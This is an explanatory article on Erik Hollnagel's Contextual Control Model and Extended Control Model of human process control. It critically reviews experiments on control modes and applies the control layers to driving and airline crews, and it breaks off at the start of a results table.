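# Erik Hollnagel's Contextual Control Model (COCOM) and Extended Control Model (ECOM)

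## How the Contextual Control Model works

The Contextual Control Model (COCOM) describes how people, usually working with machines, keep a changing process under control, such as an aircraft in flight, a power station, a forest fire or a region's gas supply. Erik Hollnagel, a Danish psychologist, set out the model in his book *Human Reliability Analysis: Context and Control* (1993). He describes control as a repeating cycle in which a person acts on their understanding of the situation, sees what happens and revises that understanding. The quality of control varies with circumstances, and Hollnagel divides it into four control modes, which range from near-random action to long-range planning. Hollnagel and Woods restated the model in *Joint Cognitive Systems* (2005) and added the Extended Control Model (ECOM), in which several such cycles run at once.

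In the early 2000s Hollnagel worked in the department of computer and information science at Linköping University in Sweden. He was already criticising the idea of the mind as an information processor in the 1970s, and in 1983 he and the American researcher David Woods proposed a field they called cognitive systems engineering. He later turned to methods for analysing reliability and safety, but in 2026 Woltjer, Rankin and colleagues still placed COCOM at the core of cognitive systems engineering in *Investigating flight crew strategies to cope with unexpected events*.

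The field's unit of analysis is the joint cognitive system, meaning the people and machines that together control a process. In *The Control Of Unpredictable Systems*, Johansson, Hollnagel and Granlund (2002) define a cognitive system as anything that can change its behaviour based on experience to limit disorder in some specific respect. Two or more cognitive systems, natural or artificial, form a joint cognitive system when they work towards an overall goal. Because this definition is based on function rather than physical make-up, the system's boundary depends on the purpose of the analysis. Woltjer and colleagues draw it around two pilots and their airliner's automation, but someone studying a whole airport might also include the air traffic controllers.

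In *A Systemic Model for Driver-in-Control*, Hollnagel, Nåbo and Lau count a driver and car as in control if no unexpected condition arises, or if one does and they can still avoid its unwanted outcomes. Under feedback control, the controller acts to correct a deviation that has already appeared. For example, an operator opens a valve after pressure in a gas pipe has dropped. Under feedforward control, the controller acts on a prediction, before a deviation occurs. For example, an operator who expects demand to rise at six o'clock fills the storage tank at five.

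Control by feedback alone is always late. The cybernetician Ross Ashby's law of requisite variety states that a regulator needs at least as much variety as the process it regulates. Johansson and colleagues infer from this law that control by feedforward alone would require perfect knowledge of every possible disturbance, which nobody has in practice. They also cite the paradox that a regulator's task is to remove variation, but it needs variation to tell how well it is doing, so the better it performs, the less information it gets. Any real controller therefore has to combine feedback and feedforward, and the higher control modes contain more feedforward.

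### The argument against fixed sequences

In 1993 Hollnagel criticised models in which an operator passes through a fixed sequence of mental steps, typically monitoring the process, detecting a change, diagnosing it, evaluating what to do and then acting. The best-known related model is the step-ladder model of the Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen. In *Testing Hollnagel’s Contextual Control Model*, Stanton, Ashleigh and colleagues summarise the objection that such models fail to explain how flexible and varied operators are and leave out the changing environment operators work in.

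Hollnagel (2000), in *Modelando a ordem da ação humana*, a Portuguese digest of his chapter on the orderliness of human action, argues that even four mental functions (observing, identifying, planning and acting) could follow one another in many different orders. Before an event, nobody can predict which order will occur. Afterwards only one order remains, and anybody can supply a rational procedure that would have produced it. Much of the neatness of a step-by-step model may therefore come from looking back at behaviour that did not follow steps at the time.

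Hollnagel calls step-by-step models procedural. They treat one sequence of actions as natural or preferred, and so imply a standard for how people ought to do the task. In a contextual model, the situation at each moment determines the next action, and no sequence is assumed in advance to be more proper or more likely than another. In *The Human in Control*, Hollnagel argues similarly about whole human-machine systems. Treating every departure from the design as a failure is reasonable when designers can specify a system completely, but they can't do so for most systems that combine people and technology.

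This is somewhat unfair to Rasmussen, who allowed experienced operators to jump from a familiar signal straight to a familiar response. But he treated that jump as a shortcut through a standard sequence, and Hollnagel's model has no standard sequence. Without one, COCOM cannot predict an operator's next mental step. It can only indicate how orderly the operator's actions are likely to be in given conditions.

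### One turn of the cycle

One example is the simulated gas network that Stanton and colleagues built for an experiment on the control modes. Four operators each look after one area. Gas enters each area at a constant rate through an adjustable tap called a regulator, but customers draw it out unevenly, and the operator learns of a change in demand only after it has happened. Pressure must stay between 10 and 38 bar, ideally close to 10. If demand exceeds supply, the operator can use gas packed into the high-pressure pipes, release some from a storage tank called the holder, or open the regulator further. Changing the total flow into the four areas carries a heavy financial penalty, so the best solutions involve trading flow with a neighbour.

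Suppose (the readings are invented) that the operator of the northern area sees 16 bar and believes that demand is level. This belief is the construct, the controller's current understanding of the situation. It guides the operator's next action, which is to leave the regulator alone and start topping up the holder. Then an event occurs: a factory begins to draw more gas. The operator receives feedback as the reading falls to 15 bar and then 14, and revises the construct. The operator now believes that demand has risen and that, at this rate, the pressure will fall below 10 bar within minutes. The revised construct guides a new action, perhaps releasing gas from the holder or asking the eastern area to give up some flow, and that action leads to further events and feedback.

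Interpreting the feedback is the hard part. In Woltjer and colleagues' version of the cycle, the controller's actions and outside disturbances together produce events. The pressure may be falling because of the factory or because the operator has just been diverting gas into the holder. Johansson and colleagues note that this is a general problem with dynamic processes, which change by themselves as well as in response to the controller. An operator who settles on the wrong cause has a wrong construct and bases the next action on it.

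Hollnagel based the cycle on the American psychologist Ulric Neisser's perceptual cycle. In *Cognition and Reality* (1976), Neisser argued that what people already know, organised in structures he called schemata, directs where they look. What they find modifies the schemata, which then direct the next look. Hollnagel applied the same loop to controlling a process. As in Neisser's account, people can in principle detect only what they know to be possible, and in practice they mostly detect what they expect. Johansson and colleagues give the example of a car with low tyre pressure. A novice driver, fully occupied with steering and pedals, does not notice the odd sound or the slight unsteadiness. An experienced driver recognises that both mean something and reacts.

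The cycle connects COCOM's three parts, which are competence, constructs and control. Competence is the set of actions and plans available to a controller. Stanton and colleagues report that Hollnagel's 1993 book divides it into an activity set and a template set. The activity set contains actions that the operator can carry out and that make sense in the present context, such as opening the regulator. The template set contains the plans, procedures, rules and heuristics that can guide those actions, such as a routine for trading flow between two areas. Constructs are what the controller knows or assumes about the situation; information-processing psychologists would call these mental models or representations. Control is how the controller selects from its competence given those constructs, and Hollnagel wrote that the "essence of control is planning".

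The separation between competence and control explains how the same operator can perform well in the morning and badly in the afternoon. An operator who forgets to call the eastern area during a sudden pressure drop still has the competence to make the call, but is selecting actions differently. Competence also limits what good control can achieve, because planning cannot produce an action outside the controller's competence.

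### The four control modes

Hollnagel thinks of control as a continuous dimension, from a high degree of control to little or none, and the four modes are characteristic regions along it. *How to assess team performance in terms of control* (Lindbom, Bergström and Henriqson, 2012) reproduces the criteria that Hollnagel and Woods gave in 2005. Subjectively available time, in the third column, is how much time the controller believes there is to assess, choose and act.

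| Control mode | Number of goals | Subjectively available time | Evaluation of outcomes | Basis for choosing actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strategic | Several | Abundant | Elaborate | Models and predictions |
| Tactical | Several, but limited | Adequate | Detailed | Plans and experience |
| Opportunistic | One or two, competing | Just adequate | Concrete | Habits and associations |
| Scrambled | One, not necessarily relevant to the task | Inadequate | Rudimentary | Random |

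In the scrambled mode, the choice of next action is "completely unpredictable or random", according to the 1993 definition that Feigh, Pritchett and colleagues quote in *Decision Making During an Airline Rescheduling Task*. A gas operator in this state might open and close the regulator without knowing what either action will do. Stanton and colleagues associate the mode with sudden emergencies, unfamiliar situations and something close to panic. Most errors occur in this mode.

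An operator in the opportunistic mode chooses the next action based on the present context alone, mainly its most salient features. In a control room, this often means responding to whichever alarm is flashing. The mode can also be useful. An operator faced with something unusual may try a response just to learn how the process reacts, which Hollnagel called explorative control.

Under tactical control, the operator's horizon extends beyond the needs of the moment, though the actions considered stay close to the immediate situation. Performance more or less follows a known rule or procedure. The gas operator might release gas from the holder whenever pressure drops below 12 bar, then check that the pressure has recovered. Under strategic control, the operator has a wider horizon and considers higher-level goals. The gas operator would estimate demand for the rest of the day and arrange trades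 with the other three areas, so that the total flow never has to change and the holder ends the day as full as it began.

The modes also differ in how much a controller considers. In Hollnagel's 2000 account, a controller with little control chooses an action by its apparent character and main effect. As control increases, the controller also considers the action's preconditions, its side effects and its bearing on other goals. Evaluation of outcomes broadens in the same way. At the lowest level, the controller judges only whether the action succeeded or failed. At higher levels, the controller compares the immediate effect with the goal, and then also looks for delayed and secondary effects. For example, a controller who checks only whether pressure has recovered may judge that opening the regulator in the northern area was a success, and miss the penalty for changing the total flow.

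Hollnagel adjusted the criteria over the years. In the 2000 version, tactical and strategic control both had "adequate" time, but by 2005 strategic control required abundant time, so time also helped to distinguish those two modes. Lindbom and colleagues class all four criteria in the table as not directly observable, so anyone assigning a mode to a real operator or team has to ask them or infer the mode from visible signs, such as how widely they search for information.

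Hollnagel seems to have changed his mind about whether one control mode is best. In 1993 he called strategic control "the ideal to strive for" because it should make performance more efficient and robust. By 2005, in Lindbom and colleagues' reading, he and Woods did not consider any mode preferable in general, because the right level of control depends on the context. The later position is easier to defend. Feigh and colleagues observed managers at a large airline who repair the flight schedule after bad weather or a breakdown. On a quiet day, a manager may compare many alternatives to minimize delays. On a busy day with major disruption, the same manager may simply run the whole fleet an hour late. This solution is crude, but there might not be time to compare every alternative before the aircraft are due to leave.

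### What moves a controller between modes

In Hollnagel's account, a change of mode results from a combination of conditions in the situation and in the person. Subjectively available time has the largest influence. According to Stanton and colleagues, this perceived time depends on the time actually available, how fast the process changes, the person's competence, the organisation's support and the interface design. An unexpected event can suddenly cut the available time by interrupting the current plan. Hollnagel expected controllers to move mainly between neighbouring modes, with some possibility of a direct jump between tactical and scrambled. Experimenters have since checked this against behaviour.

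The controller's actions also affect the control mode. Suppose the northern operator, already in the scrambled mode, closes the regulator instead of opening it. The mistake uses up a few seconds and the pressure now falls faster, so the goal is further off and there is less time to reach it. The operator notices this, feels the shortage of time more keenly, and has even less reason to stop and evaluate. A correct action has the opposite effect. If the operator releases gas from the holder and the pressure steadies, the goal is closer and more time seems available. The operator can then consult a procedure or telephone a colleague, and control moves up the scale.

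Because of this loop, Hollnagel and Woods treat control as something a joint cognitive system has to keep and sometimes recover. Lindbom and colleagues describe it as the ability to maintain a control mode despite disturbances and to regain a mode after losing it. An early mistake matters beyond its direct damage because it leaves worse conditions for the next choice. Similarly, an action that only slows the process down can be valuable because it gives the controller time to choose the next action properly.

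Controllers move between modes according to how much time they believe they have, and they can overestimate or underestimate it. An operator who has three minutes but thinks there are only thirty seconds will take the first response that comes to mind. An operator who makes the opposite mistake will start a plan that there is no time to finish. Feigh and colleagues conclude that misjudging the available time can put a controller in a mode that does not give the best possible performance, including one that is too high for the situation.

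### Time and the loss of control

In his book *The ETTO Principle*, in a passage that mamund (2014) reproduces, Hollnagel rejected classical economic decision theory's assumption that the alternatives and criteria stay constant while somebody decides. He argued that taking time into account reduces the need for elaborate theories about the limits of human information processing. Limited capacity is the "inability to be fast enough" for the time available, not a property of a person or system in isolation, so an operator with ample capacity for a slow process may lack capacity for a fast one. In later work on timely response, Johansson and Lundberg argue that expectations about timing shape control at least as much as an understanding of causes does, and that models of human performance rarely include these expectations.

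Hollnagel's paper *Time and time again* (2002) and the 2005 book with Woods express the point as a comparison of durations. A controller needs time to evaluate what has happened, time to choose an action and time to carry it out. Control is under threat when these together exceed the time available before the process moves on:

T(evaluate) + T(choose) + T(act) > T(available)

Suppose the pressure in the gas network is falling and will drop below 10 bar in 60 seconds. The operator needs 25 seconds to work out why, 20 to decide what to do, and 30 to enter the commands and let them take effect. The total is 75 seconds, which is 15 more than the operator has. The table compares this case with four others, each of which changes one of these times by 20 seconds.

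| Case (all times in seconds, invented) | Evaluate | Choose | Act | Total needed | Available | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 25 | 20 | 30 | 75 | 60 | −15 |
| A display shows the cause at once | 5 | 20 | 30 | 55 | 60 | +5 |
| The team agreed on the response beforehand | 25 | 0 | 30 | 55 | 60 | +5 |
| One command replaces several | 25 | 20 | 10 | 55 | 60 | +5 |
| Extra gas in the pipes slows the fall in pressure | 25 | 20 | 30 | 75 | 80 | +5 |

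The last four rows have the same margin, but the remedies are quite different. The display involves interface design, and the single command involves automation. Agreeing on a response beforehand is feedforward control because the team makes the choice when nobody is in a hurry, but it helps only if the team has predicted the right kind of event. The extra gas slows the process without changing the operator's speed.

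An operator can also save time by cutting the evaluation from 25 seconds to 5 without any better display, which brings the total down to the same 55. This does no harm if the operator guesses the cause correctly, but after a wrong guess, 55 of the 60 seconds have gone on an action that does not help, and only 5 remain in which to evaluate, choose and act again. The example shows how an operator slides into the scrambled mode, where evaluation becomes rudimentary because it is the easiest step to shorten under pressure.

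The sum is a simplification because it assumes that the controller finishes evaluating before choosing and finishes choosing before acting. This fixed order is odd in Hollnagel's work, since he argued so firmly against fixed orders, although his cycle does leave open which action follows which. People often overlap these activities, so steps that add up to 75 seconds may take less time than that. An operator can read the next pressure figure while the last command is still taking effect, and may also be thinking about the end of the day. Drivers likewise hold their lane, overtake and keep an eye on the fuel gauge at the same time. Hollnagel and colleagues concluded from such cases that a model of driving has to allow control on several levels simultaneously.

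## Tests of the four control modes

In 2001 Stanton and colleagues published what they considered the first independent test of COCOM, using the simulated gas network. They divided 96 people, about three quarters of them students, into 24 teams of four. In twelve of the teams, the members worked in the same room, while in the other twelve they worked in separate places and communicated by telephone and video.

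Each team also used one of two interfaces. The virtual interface was a three-dimensional picture of the regulator, pipes, holder and customers. The abstract interface reduced the state of an area to six numbers and drew them as the corners of a red hexagon, next to a regular green hexagon that marked the best possible result. This interface showed only predictions for the end of the day. Six teams worked under each combination of location and interface. After an hour's training, every team ran the network for about an hour without help. One of the researchers then assigned each minute of the videotapes to a control mode.

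### Movement between neighbouring modes

The teams changed mode 280 times, and 275 of these changes were to a neighbouring mode, as Hollnagel had expected.

| Pair of modes | Neighbours? | Moves to the lower mode | Moves to the higher mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategic and tactical | Yes | 17 | 5 |
| Tactical and opportunistic | Yes | 87 | 77 |
| Opportunistic and scrambled | Yes | 44 | 45 |
| Strategic and opportunistic | No | 2 | 0 |
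| Tactical and scrambled | No | 3 | 0 |
| Strategic and scrambled | No | 0 | 0 |

Stanton and colleagues took this as confirmation of the model. They also pointed out that teams often returned to a higher mode, so control did not simply deteriorate over the hour. Strategic control was an exception, because teams left it 19 times and entered it only five. At least 14 teams must therefore have started in strategic control and finished in another mode, unless some entered it after minutes with no interaction, which the researchers plotted separately.

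The figure of 275 out of 280 is weaker evidence for COCOM than it looks, because almost any theory that puts the modes in this order would predict mostly single steps. The gas teams changed mode only about once every five minutes, and the coder rated them every minute. Similarly, if someone recorded the temperature every hour as cold, cool, warm or hot, nearly all the changes would be between neighbouring words, because temperature moves slowly compared with an hour. Stanton and colleagues gave no baseline for comparison. If a team leaving one mode had been equally likely to enter any of the other three, about 165 of the changes would have been between neighbours, or about 220 after allowing for some modes being more common than others. The result therefore rules out random switching, but that was never a likely alternative.

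The coder may have added to the effect, since someone who knows that the modes form a scale and has just rated one minute as tactical may hesitate to rate the next as scrambled. Stanton and colleagues acknowledge that the absence of jumps between strategic and scrambled control could be due to "the vagaries of the categorisation scheme". But rating whole minutes could also work against the hypothesis, because a team that passed through opportunistic control in twenty seconds would appear to have skipped it.

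Stanton and colleagues are also inconsistent about what counted as a failure. In their introduction, they accept that COCOM allows some direct movement between tactical and scrambled control, but in their results they list the three jumps from tactical to scrambled as contrary to the model. Under the introduction's version, only two changes of mode were contrary, so the total is almost the same. The larger problem is that their hypothesis allows "some possibility" of jumping without specifying how many jumps would have refuted it.

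Rauffet, Said and colleagues got a less orderly result in *Cognitive Control Modes and Mental Workload* (2020). Twenty male students, aged 18 to 21, managed the fuel in a simulated aircraft. They had to keep two tanks near 2,500 units as the engines drained them, using pumps that sometimes broke down. Each seven-minute run began with an easier period and ended with a harder one, in which a pump stayed out of action for a long time. In 56 comparisons of the two periods, the mode changed 30 times. Nine of these changes skipped at least one mode, including three that went from strategic straight to scrambled. The other 21 were between neighbouring modes, compared with about 19 expected if each change had been equally likely to lead to any of the other three modes.

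Rauffet and colleagues nevertheless conclude that people move through the modes linearly, mainly because most participants who left tactical control went to a neighbouring mode. Each period lasted three or four minutes, long enough for somebody to pass through an intermediate mode unnoticed, so their comparison cannot show whether this conclusion is right. With shorter periods, their method would have favoured small steps, because they identified the modes from fuel levels, and a falling fuel level has to pass through the opportunistic range before it reaches the scrambled one.

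### Working together and apart

Stanton and colleagues' comparison of locations is more informative than their count of mode changes. Teams in one room spent more time in tactical control than remote teams with the abstract interface, and less time in scrambled control than remote teams with the virtual interface. These differences were large. When the researchers compared the six teams that shared a room and a virtual interface with the six remote teams that had the abstract interface, the team in the shared room had more tactical time in 35 of the 36 possible pairings and tied in the other.

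Teams that shared a room spent significantly more time in tactical control than remote teams with the abstract interface, but not significantly more than remote teams with the virtual one. They spent significantly less time in scrambled control only when compared with remote teams using the virtual interface. Among the remote teams, those with the abstract interface spent more time in opportunistic control. When teams shared a room, the interface made no significant difference to the time spent in any mode.

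The researchers' observations help explain the pattern. In some remote sessions, nobody spoke for the first several minutes. The abstract display gave its users less to look at, which should have given them more time to plan, but remote team members tended to work alone. After a couple of steps in the simulation, some found that their hexagon was badly out of shape and rushed to correct it. In the shared rooms, one person often coordinated, another did the arithmetic, and people helped colleagues who were stuck.

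The reliability of the coding is a weakness too. A second researcher coded only three of the 24 tapes, and the two sets of ratings had a rank correlation of 0.793. A rank correlation measures whether two coders put the minutes in a similar order, not whether they chose the same mode. If one coder had rated every minute one mode lower than the other, the correlation would be 1 even though they never agreed. Stanton and colleagues did not report how often the coders chose the same mode, or how often they would have done so by chance. The coder could also see from the tapes whether a team was in one room, and so could not be blind to the condition.

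Stanton and colleagues acknowledge that they assume tactical behaviour is more desirable than scrambled behaviour. They did not compare scores across modes, so the experiment did not establish that tactical teams ran the network better. They mention that the best team shared a room, used the abstract interface and planned constantly, but this is only one team.

### Time limits and performance

Feigh and colleagues did measure performance. They asked 16 undergraduates with no experience of airline scheduling to manage a small airline with four airports, four aircraft and 12 to 16 flights. When bad weather or a maintenance problem disrupted the schedule, the participant had to find a solution that stranded as few passengers as possible. Each participant worked under four time limits (3, 8, 13 and 18 minutes), and the researchers balanced the order of these to limit the effects of practice.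 Participants could also look up extra information, but this took time.

At the start, the researchers explained Hollnagel's four modes to the participants. After each run, participants rated the mode they had used for most of it from 1 to 10, with scrambled at 1, opportunistic at 4, tactical at 7 and strategic at 10. The researchers ranked the four best solutions to each problem from 1 to 4 and gave any other valid solution a 5 and invalid or unfinished ones a 6.

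The time limit affected the mode participants reported, which was higher with 13 or 18 minutes than with 3, though it did not rise steadily across all four limits. The particular disruption they faced also affected the mode. The time limit had no significant overall effect on performance (p = 0.096), and performance did not differ significantly between modes overall. In pairwise comparisons, it differed significantly only between opportunistic and scrambled control (p = 0.033). Four modes give six possible pairs, so one result at that level is weak evidence, and Feigh and colleagues somewhat overstate it when they conclude that the ratings had a significant relationship to performance.

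In a final eight-minute run, the researchers interrupted participants after two minutes with news that an aircraft was diverting because of a bomb threat. Ten of the 16 reported changing control mode. The interruption raised their ratings of mental demand, time pressure and frustration, but the group did not move consistently up or down the scale of modes. People who reported a change in either direction were more frustrated than those who reported none.

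Many of the poor solutions came from participants who called themselves scrambled, as one would expect. Others came from people who reported tactical control with three or 13 minutes, or opportunistic control with eight. Feigh and colleagues suggest that some participants were too ambitious, starting a careful approach that could have produced a good solution but that they did not have time to finish. A cruder method might have given them a usable answer. This would also explain why people in some earlier experiments made worse decisions with more time, if having extra time led them to choose a method that needed even more.

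The explanation fits the three-minute cases well. It fits the others less well, because 13 minutes was the second-longest limit and opportunistic control is not very ambitious. The self-ratings may also reflect the result, because participants rated their mode at the end of the run, when they also wrote down how many passengers they had stranded. Someone who had just handled the schedule badly may be more inclined to describe their approach as scrambled. The ratings correlated with frustration and with how well participants thought they had done, but not significantly with mental demand or effort. Feigh and colleagues read this as evidence that a control mode is more than a consequence of workload, but the same pattern would appear if participants were partly rating their own success.

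### Whether a higher mode is better

Kim, Stanslaski and Dorneich tested the idea of a mismatch more directly in *Adaptive Decision-Making Under Pressure* (2026). Thirty-seven people played an air traffic control simulation in three sessions, at four levels of difficulty. Questionnaires with answers tied to specific behaviour measured the players' control mode and perceived cognitive resources, roughly how much mental capacity they felt they had. The researchers measured performance from the simulation's logs.

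Harder levels reduced the resources that players felt they had, and experience increased them. Players with more perceived resources and more experience used modes nearer the strategic end. Kim and colleagues also found that perceived resources mediated the effect of difficulty on mode, meaning that harder levels led players to use less strategic modes at least partly by making them feel they had fewer resources.

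Planful control was associated with higher performance when players reported ample resources and the task was complex. Performance declined when players chose a planful mode despite feeling short of resources. This supports Feigh and colleagues' interpretation with more people and a better design. Kim and colleagues followed the same individuals across sessions and levels, so they could examine changes within a person. Without those comparisons, the result might only have meant that capable people plan more and also score higher.

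Kim and colleagues' account differs somewhat from Hollnagel's, which emphasised available time over limited mental capacity, because it includes perceived cognitive resources. In a fast simulation, a player with aircraft piling up probably feels short of both time and capacity, but a tired controller on a quiet night could have plenty of time and little capacity. It is not obvious from COCOM which mode that controller would adopt.

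Rauffet and colleagues provide another reason to doubt that the highest mode is always best. During the fuel task, they used light sensors on the forehead to measure oxygen in the blood at the front of the brain, where higher levels indicate more mental effort. At most of the sensor positions, oxygen levels were lower in tactical control than in any other mode, including strategic. Because tactical participants also kept both tanks within limits, the researchers call it the most efficient mode. But participants seldom maintained it when the task was harder. They were in tactical control in 26 of the 56 easier periods and only three of the harder ones, whereas strategic control rose from 23 periods to 28. Perhaps the extra effort of strategic control is unnecessary while the pumps are working but helps when one fails.

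That study's definition of strategic control is debatable, though. Rauffet and colleagues counted participants as strategic if they stayed within limits and let at least one tank rise above 2,750 units. They treated the surplus as a safety margin, which makes sense if the participant was preparing for a breakdown, but a participant who forgot to turn off a pump could have produced the same reading.

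These results favour Hollnagel and Woods's 2005 view that the best mode depends on the context over Hollnagel's 1993 view that strategic control is the ideal. They don't yet prove that choosing the wrong mode causes poor performance, because participants in all of these experiments adopted their own modes. A player who is losing track of the aircraft may feel short of capacity, keep trying to plan, and score badly because the traffic is already unmanageable. Researchers could separate these explanations by telling some participants to plan ahead and others to respond to whatever is most urgent, and varying the time available.

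### The circularity objection

Available time is one of the criteria that distinguish the modes, which makes it hard to test whether time determines the mode. For example, a coder might watch an operator hurrying as the pressure falls and rate that minute as scrambled partly because the operator seems to have run out of time. If the researchers then report that scrambled control occurs when time is short, their result partly reflects their own coding rule.

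The objection affects the four experiments differently, depending on how the researchers identified the mode.

| Experiment | Basis for identifying the mode | Relationship that is partly built in | Relationship less open to the objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanton and colleagues | One researcher's judgement of the tapes | Time pressure and mode | Location and mode |
| Feigh and colleagues | Participants' ratings of themselves | Time limit and mode | Mode and quality of the solution |
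| Rauffet and colleagues | Fuel levels in the tanks | Mode and performance | Mode and brain oxygen |
| Kim and colleagues | Participants' questionnaires | Perceived resources and mode | Mode and logged performance |

Feigh and colleagues avoid part of the problem because they set the time limits themselves. The definitions they quote from Hollnagel's 1993 book also describe how people choose actions and how far ahead they look, not how much time they have. Still, every participant knew the time limit when giving the rating. A better test would have someone else judge the mode from a record of the participant's choices that omits the clock and the final score.

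Rauffet and colleagues did not use time to identify the mode, but their method is circular in a different way. They defined strategic and tactical control as keeping the tanks within limits, and opportunistic and scrambled control as failing to do so, so the higher modes were bound to perform better. The link between difficulty and mode is also partly built in, because a broken pump drains the tanks faster and the fuel level then determines the mode.

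In Kim and colleagues' simulation, performance declined when players combined planful control with low perceived resources. This mismatch result is the hardest one to dismiss. The definitions of the modes don't require it, and if players had simply called themselves planful whenever they did well, planful ratings would have accompanied good performance regardless of resources.

A defender of COCOM can reply that the model is a descriptive vocabulary, and that the link between time and mode is part of how the modes are defined. A doctor who defines a fever as a high temperature does not need an experiment to show that feverish patients are hot. The word is useful because it sorts patients in a way that helps treatment. Similarly, Stanton and colleagues found that four broad modes gave them more manageable data than a detailed breakdown of each action, and revealed differences between teams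 in one room and teams working apart.

This is a reasonable defence of using the modes, but it gives up some of what Hollnagel and his testers claimed. If shortage of time is part of the definition of scrambled control, finding the two together cannot confirm the model. Hollnagel also made causal claims, such as that a mistake leaves less time and so reduces control further, and these need evidence from measurements that are independent of each other. Even with a purely descriptive vocabulary, different observers have to apply the same word to the same behaviour. The comparison of three tapes in the gas experiment does not show that they do.

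## How the Extended Control Model works

COCOM describes a single control cycle, which suits a gas operator whose main concern is one pressure reading. A driver hurrying to catch a ferry keeps the car in its lane, stays a safe distance behind a lorry, follows a route and tries to reach the port before boarding closes. ECOM models each of these tasks as a separate control cycle with its own goal and pace.

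Earlier researchers had also divided driving into levels. In 1985 the Dutch psychologist John Michon proposed three: strategic (planning the journey), tactical (manoeuvring) and operational (handling the car). Michon thought a complete model also had to explain how control switches between levels at the right moments. Hollnagel and colleagues objected that switching puts control on only one level at a time, whereas drivers keep steering while they plan. They made the same objection to Rasmussen's distinction between skill-based, rule-based and knowledge-based behaviour. They also rejected models built from lists of driving tasks, including one list of 1,700 subtasks, because such models cannot represent time.

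Their alternative, which came from a project at the carmaker Saab, treats the driver and the car as one joint cognitive system. The 2003 version already has the four control layers that Hollnagel and Woods used for ECOM two years later.

### The four control layers

| Control layer | What the driver controls | Type of control | Typical duration | Attention needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targeting | Destination and arrival time | Feedforward | Minutes, mostly before the journey | High |
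| Monitoring | Route, traffic, hazards and the state of the car | Feedback and feedforward | Ten minutes to the whole journey | High for traffic, low for the car |
| Regulating | Speed, gaps and manoeuvres | Feedback and some feedforward | One second to one minute | High for unusual manoeuvres |
| Tracking | Moment-to-moment steering and speed | Feedback | Under a second | None |

Tracking keeps the car where the driver wants it. The driver sees the car drift towards the white line and turns the wheel slightly, or sees the gap to the lorry shrink and eases off the accelerator. This is feedback control, and skilled drivers hardly notice they are doing it. A machine can do it too, as cruise control does when it holds a set speed.

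Regulating sets the target values that tracking maintains. To overtake a lorry, for example, a driver chooses a speed and a position in the next lane, which become the new targets for acceleration and steering. Most regulating is a response to what other vehicles have just done, but a driver who slows down before a bend is acting on a prediction.

Monitoring produces the plans that regulating carries out. In driving, monitoring includes glancing at the fuel gauge from time to time, reading road signs and watching continuously for hazards. A low fuel reading is feedback, while a sign warning of ice ahead allows feedforward control.

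Targeting sets the destination and the criteria for the drive, such as arriving by half past five. It takes only a few minutes, though the goal may last all day. The driver gets no simple feedback on how well the journey is going overall, and so relies on a loose impression, such as the estimated distance left. Hollnagel and colleagues suggest that a landmark, the time or a sudden uneasy feeling of being in the wrong place can prompt the driver to check.

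### How the layers affect one another

Goals pass down through the layers and observations pass up. Suppose the driver hears on the radio that the ferry will leave half an hour early. At the targeting layer, the goal changes to an earlier arrival time. At the monitoring layer, the driver swaps the coast road for the motorway. At the regulating layer, they speed up and accept shorter gaps. Tracking then becomes harder, because a faster car travels further during a moment's inattention. Hollnagel and colleagues use a changed arrival time as an example of how a disturbance at the top layer can lead to riskier manoeuvres.

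Disturbances also travel upwards. If the car slides on a patch of ice and its stability system brakes a wheel, the driver will probably lower their target speed and carry on. After a third slide, they may conclude that the whole road is icy and look for another route. If the other route is too slow, they may have to give up on the ferry.

Lundberg and Johansson (2020) point out in *A framework for describing interaction* that each layer needs its own kind of knowledge. They give the example of a cyclist trying to overtake another. The cyclist only has to sense that the bicycle is wobbling to keep it upright, but deciding whether to continue overtaking also requires knowing that the road has become slippery and that they will lose control before reaching the speed they need. ECOM, like COCOM, has no fixed order of steps, so it can describe the cyclist making both decisions at once.

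Hollnagel and colleagues consider a driver and car to be effectively in control only if they are in control on all four layers at once. They also distinguish driving well from achieving the purpose of the drive, since a driver can steer perfectly towards the wrong port.

### Layers and modes

A control layer is what somebody is controlling, and a control mode is how well they are controlling it. Targeting, which is a layer, is therefore different from strategic control, which is a mode. Suppose a ferry company cancels a sailing, and a driver who was booked on it heads for the first other port that comes to mind. The driver is targeting, because they are choosing a destination, but opportunistically. A driver who first compares sailing times, fuel and the weather at three ports is also targeting, but strategically.

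Modes and levels of control are easy to confuse because their names overlap. Michon's levels include strategic and tactical, which are also the names of two of Hollnagel's modes. Hollnagel and colleagues added to the confusion in 2003 by introducing ECOM's four layers as "modes or levels of control".

Layers and modes are not completely independent. Strategic control involves several goals and a wide horizon, so a driver who never thinks about the destination can hardly be in strategic control. The criteria for the modes are also difficult to apply to tracking, because it is unclear what an elaborate evaluation of a tiny steering correction would be, particularly one the driver makes without paying attention. Researchers can avoid this problem by assigning a mode to a whole activity instead of to each layer.

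ECOM has four layers, but that number is not essential. In a 2005 passage quoted by Woltjer and colleagues, Hollnagel and Woods call the assumption of multiple layers crucial, but not their number. Lundberg and Johansson split the targeting layer in two, separating overall goals from the trade-offs between them. Hollnagel (2024) describes air transport as a similar set of nested loops, running from pilots through supervisors and managers to the regulatory body, though he doesn't use ECOM's names for them. Feedback takes hours or days near the bottom but months or years near the top, where it arrives after other people have filtered it several times.

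Analysts can change the number of layers in ECOM, which makes it easy to adapt to a new job. It also makes the model harder to test, because an analyst who finds no pattern with four layers can try again with five.

### Twelve crews in a Boeing 747

Woltjer and colleagues published the most detailed application of ECOM to aviation in March 2026. They analysed two flight simulator experiments at the Netherlands Aerospace Centre, in which professional airline crews faced several unexpected problems in a row.

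In one experiment, 12 crews were landing a Boeing 747 after a long flight. A change in the wind forced each crew to abandon the landing and climb away (a go-around). The autopilot then stopped following the heading the crew had selected. Next, a bird strike caused engine 1 to fail and damaged engines 3 and 4, which kept surging and stalling until the crew reduced their thrust. Crews could return to the airport quickly or stay in the air to diagnose the faults.

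The researchers sorted what the pilots and the automation did into ECOM's layers. Moving the thrust levers counted as tracking, whether a pilot or the automation did it, and selecting a heading counted as regulating. Replanning the flight path and deciding whether a pilot or the autopilot should fly it counted as monitoring. Considering another runway or airport counted as targeting.

Three industry experts scored each crew by counting how many of the expected actions it carried out. The list for managing the engines had seven items, such as reducing thrust on the damaged engines and running the engine failure checklist. The list for the second approach had eight, including getting weather information from air traffic control and not landing with a tailwind.

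Woltjer and colleagues had limited time for analysis, so they selected nine crews to classify by control mode and describe in detail. Five were from the lower end of the expert scores and four from the higher end.

| Crew | Mode, engines | Score, engines | Mode, second approach | Score, second approach |
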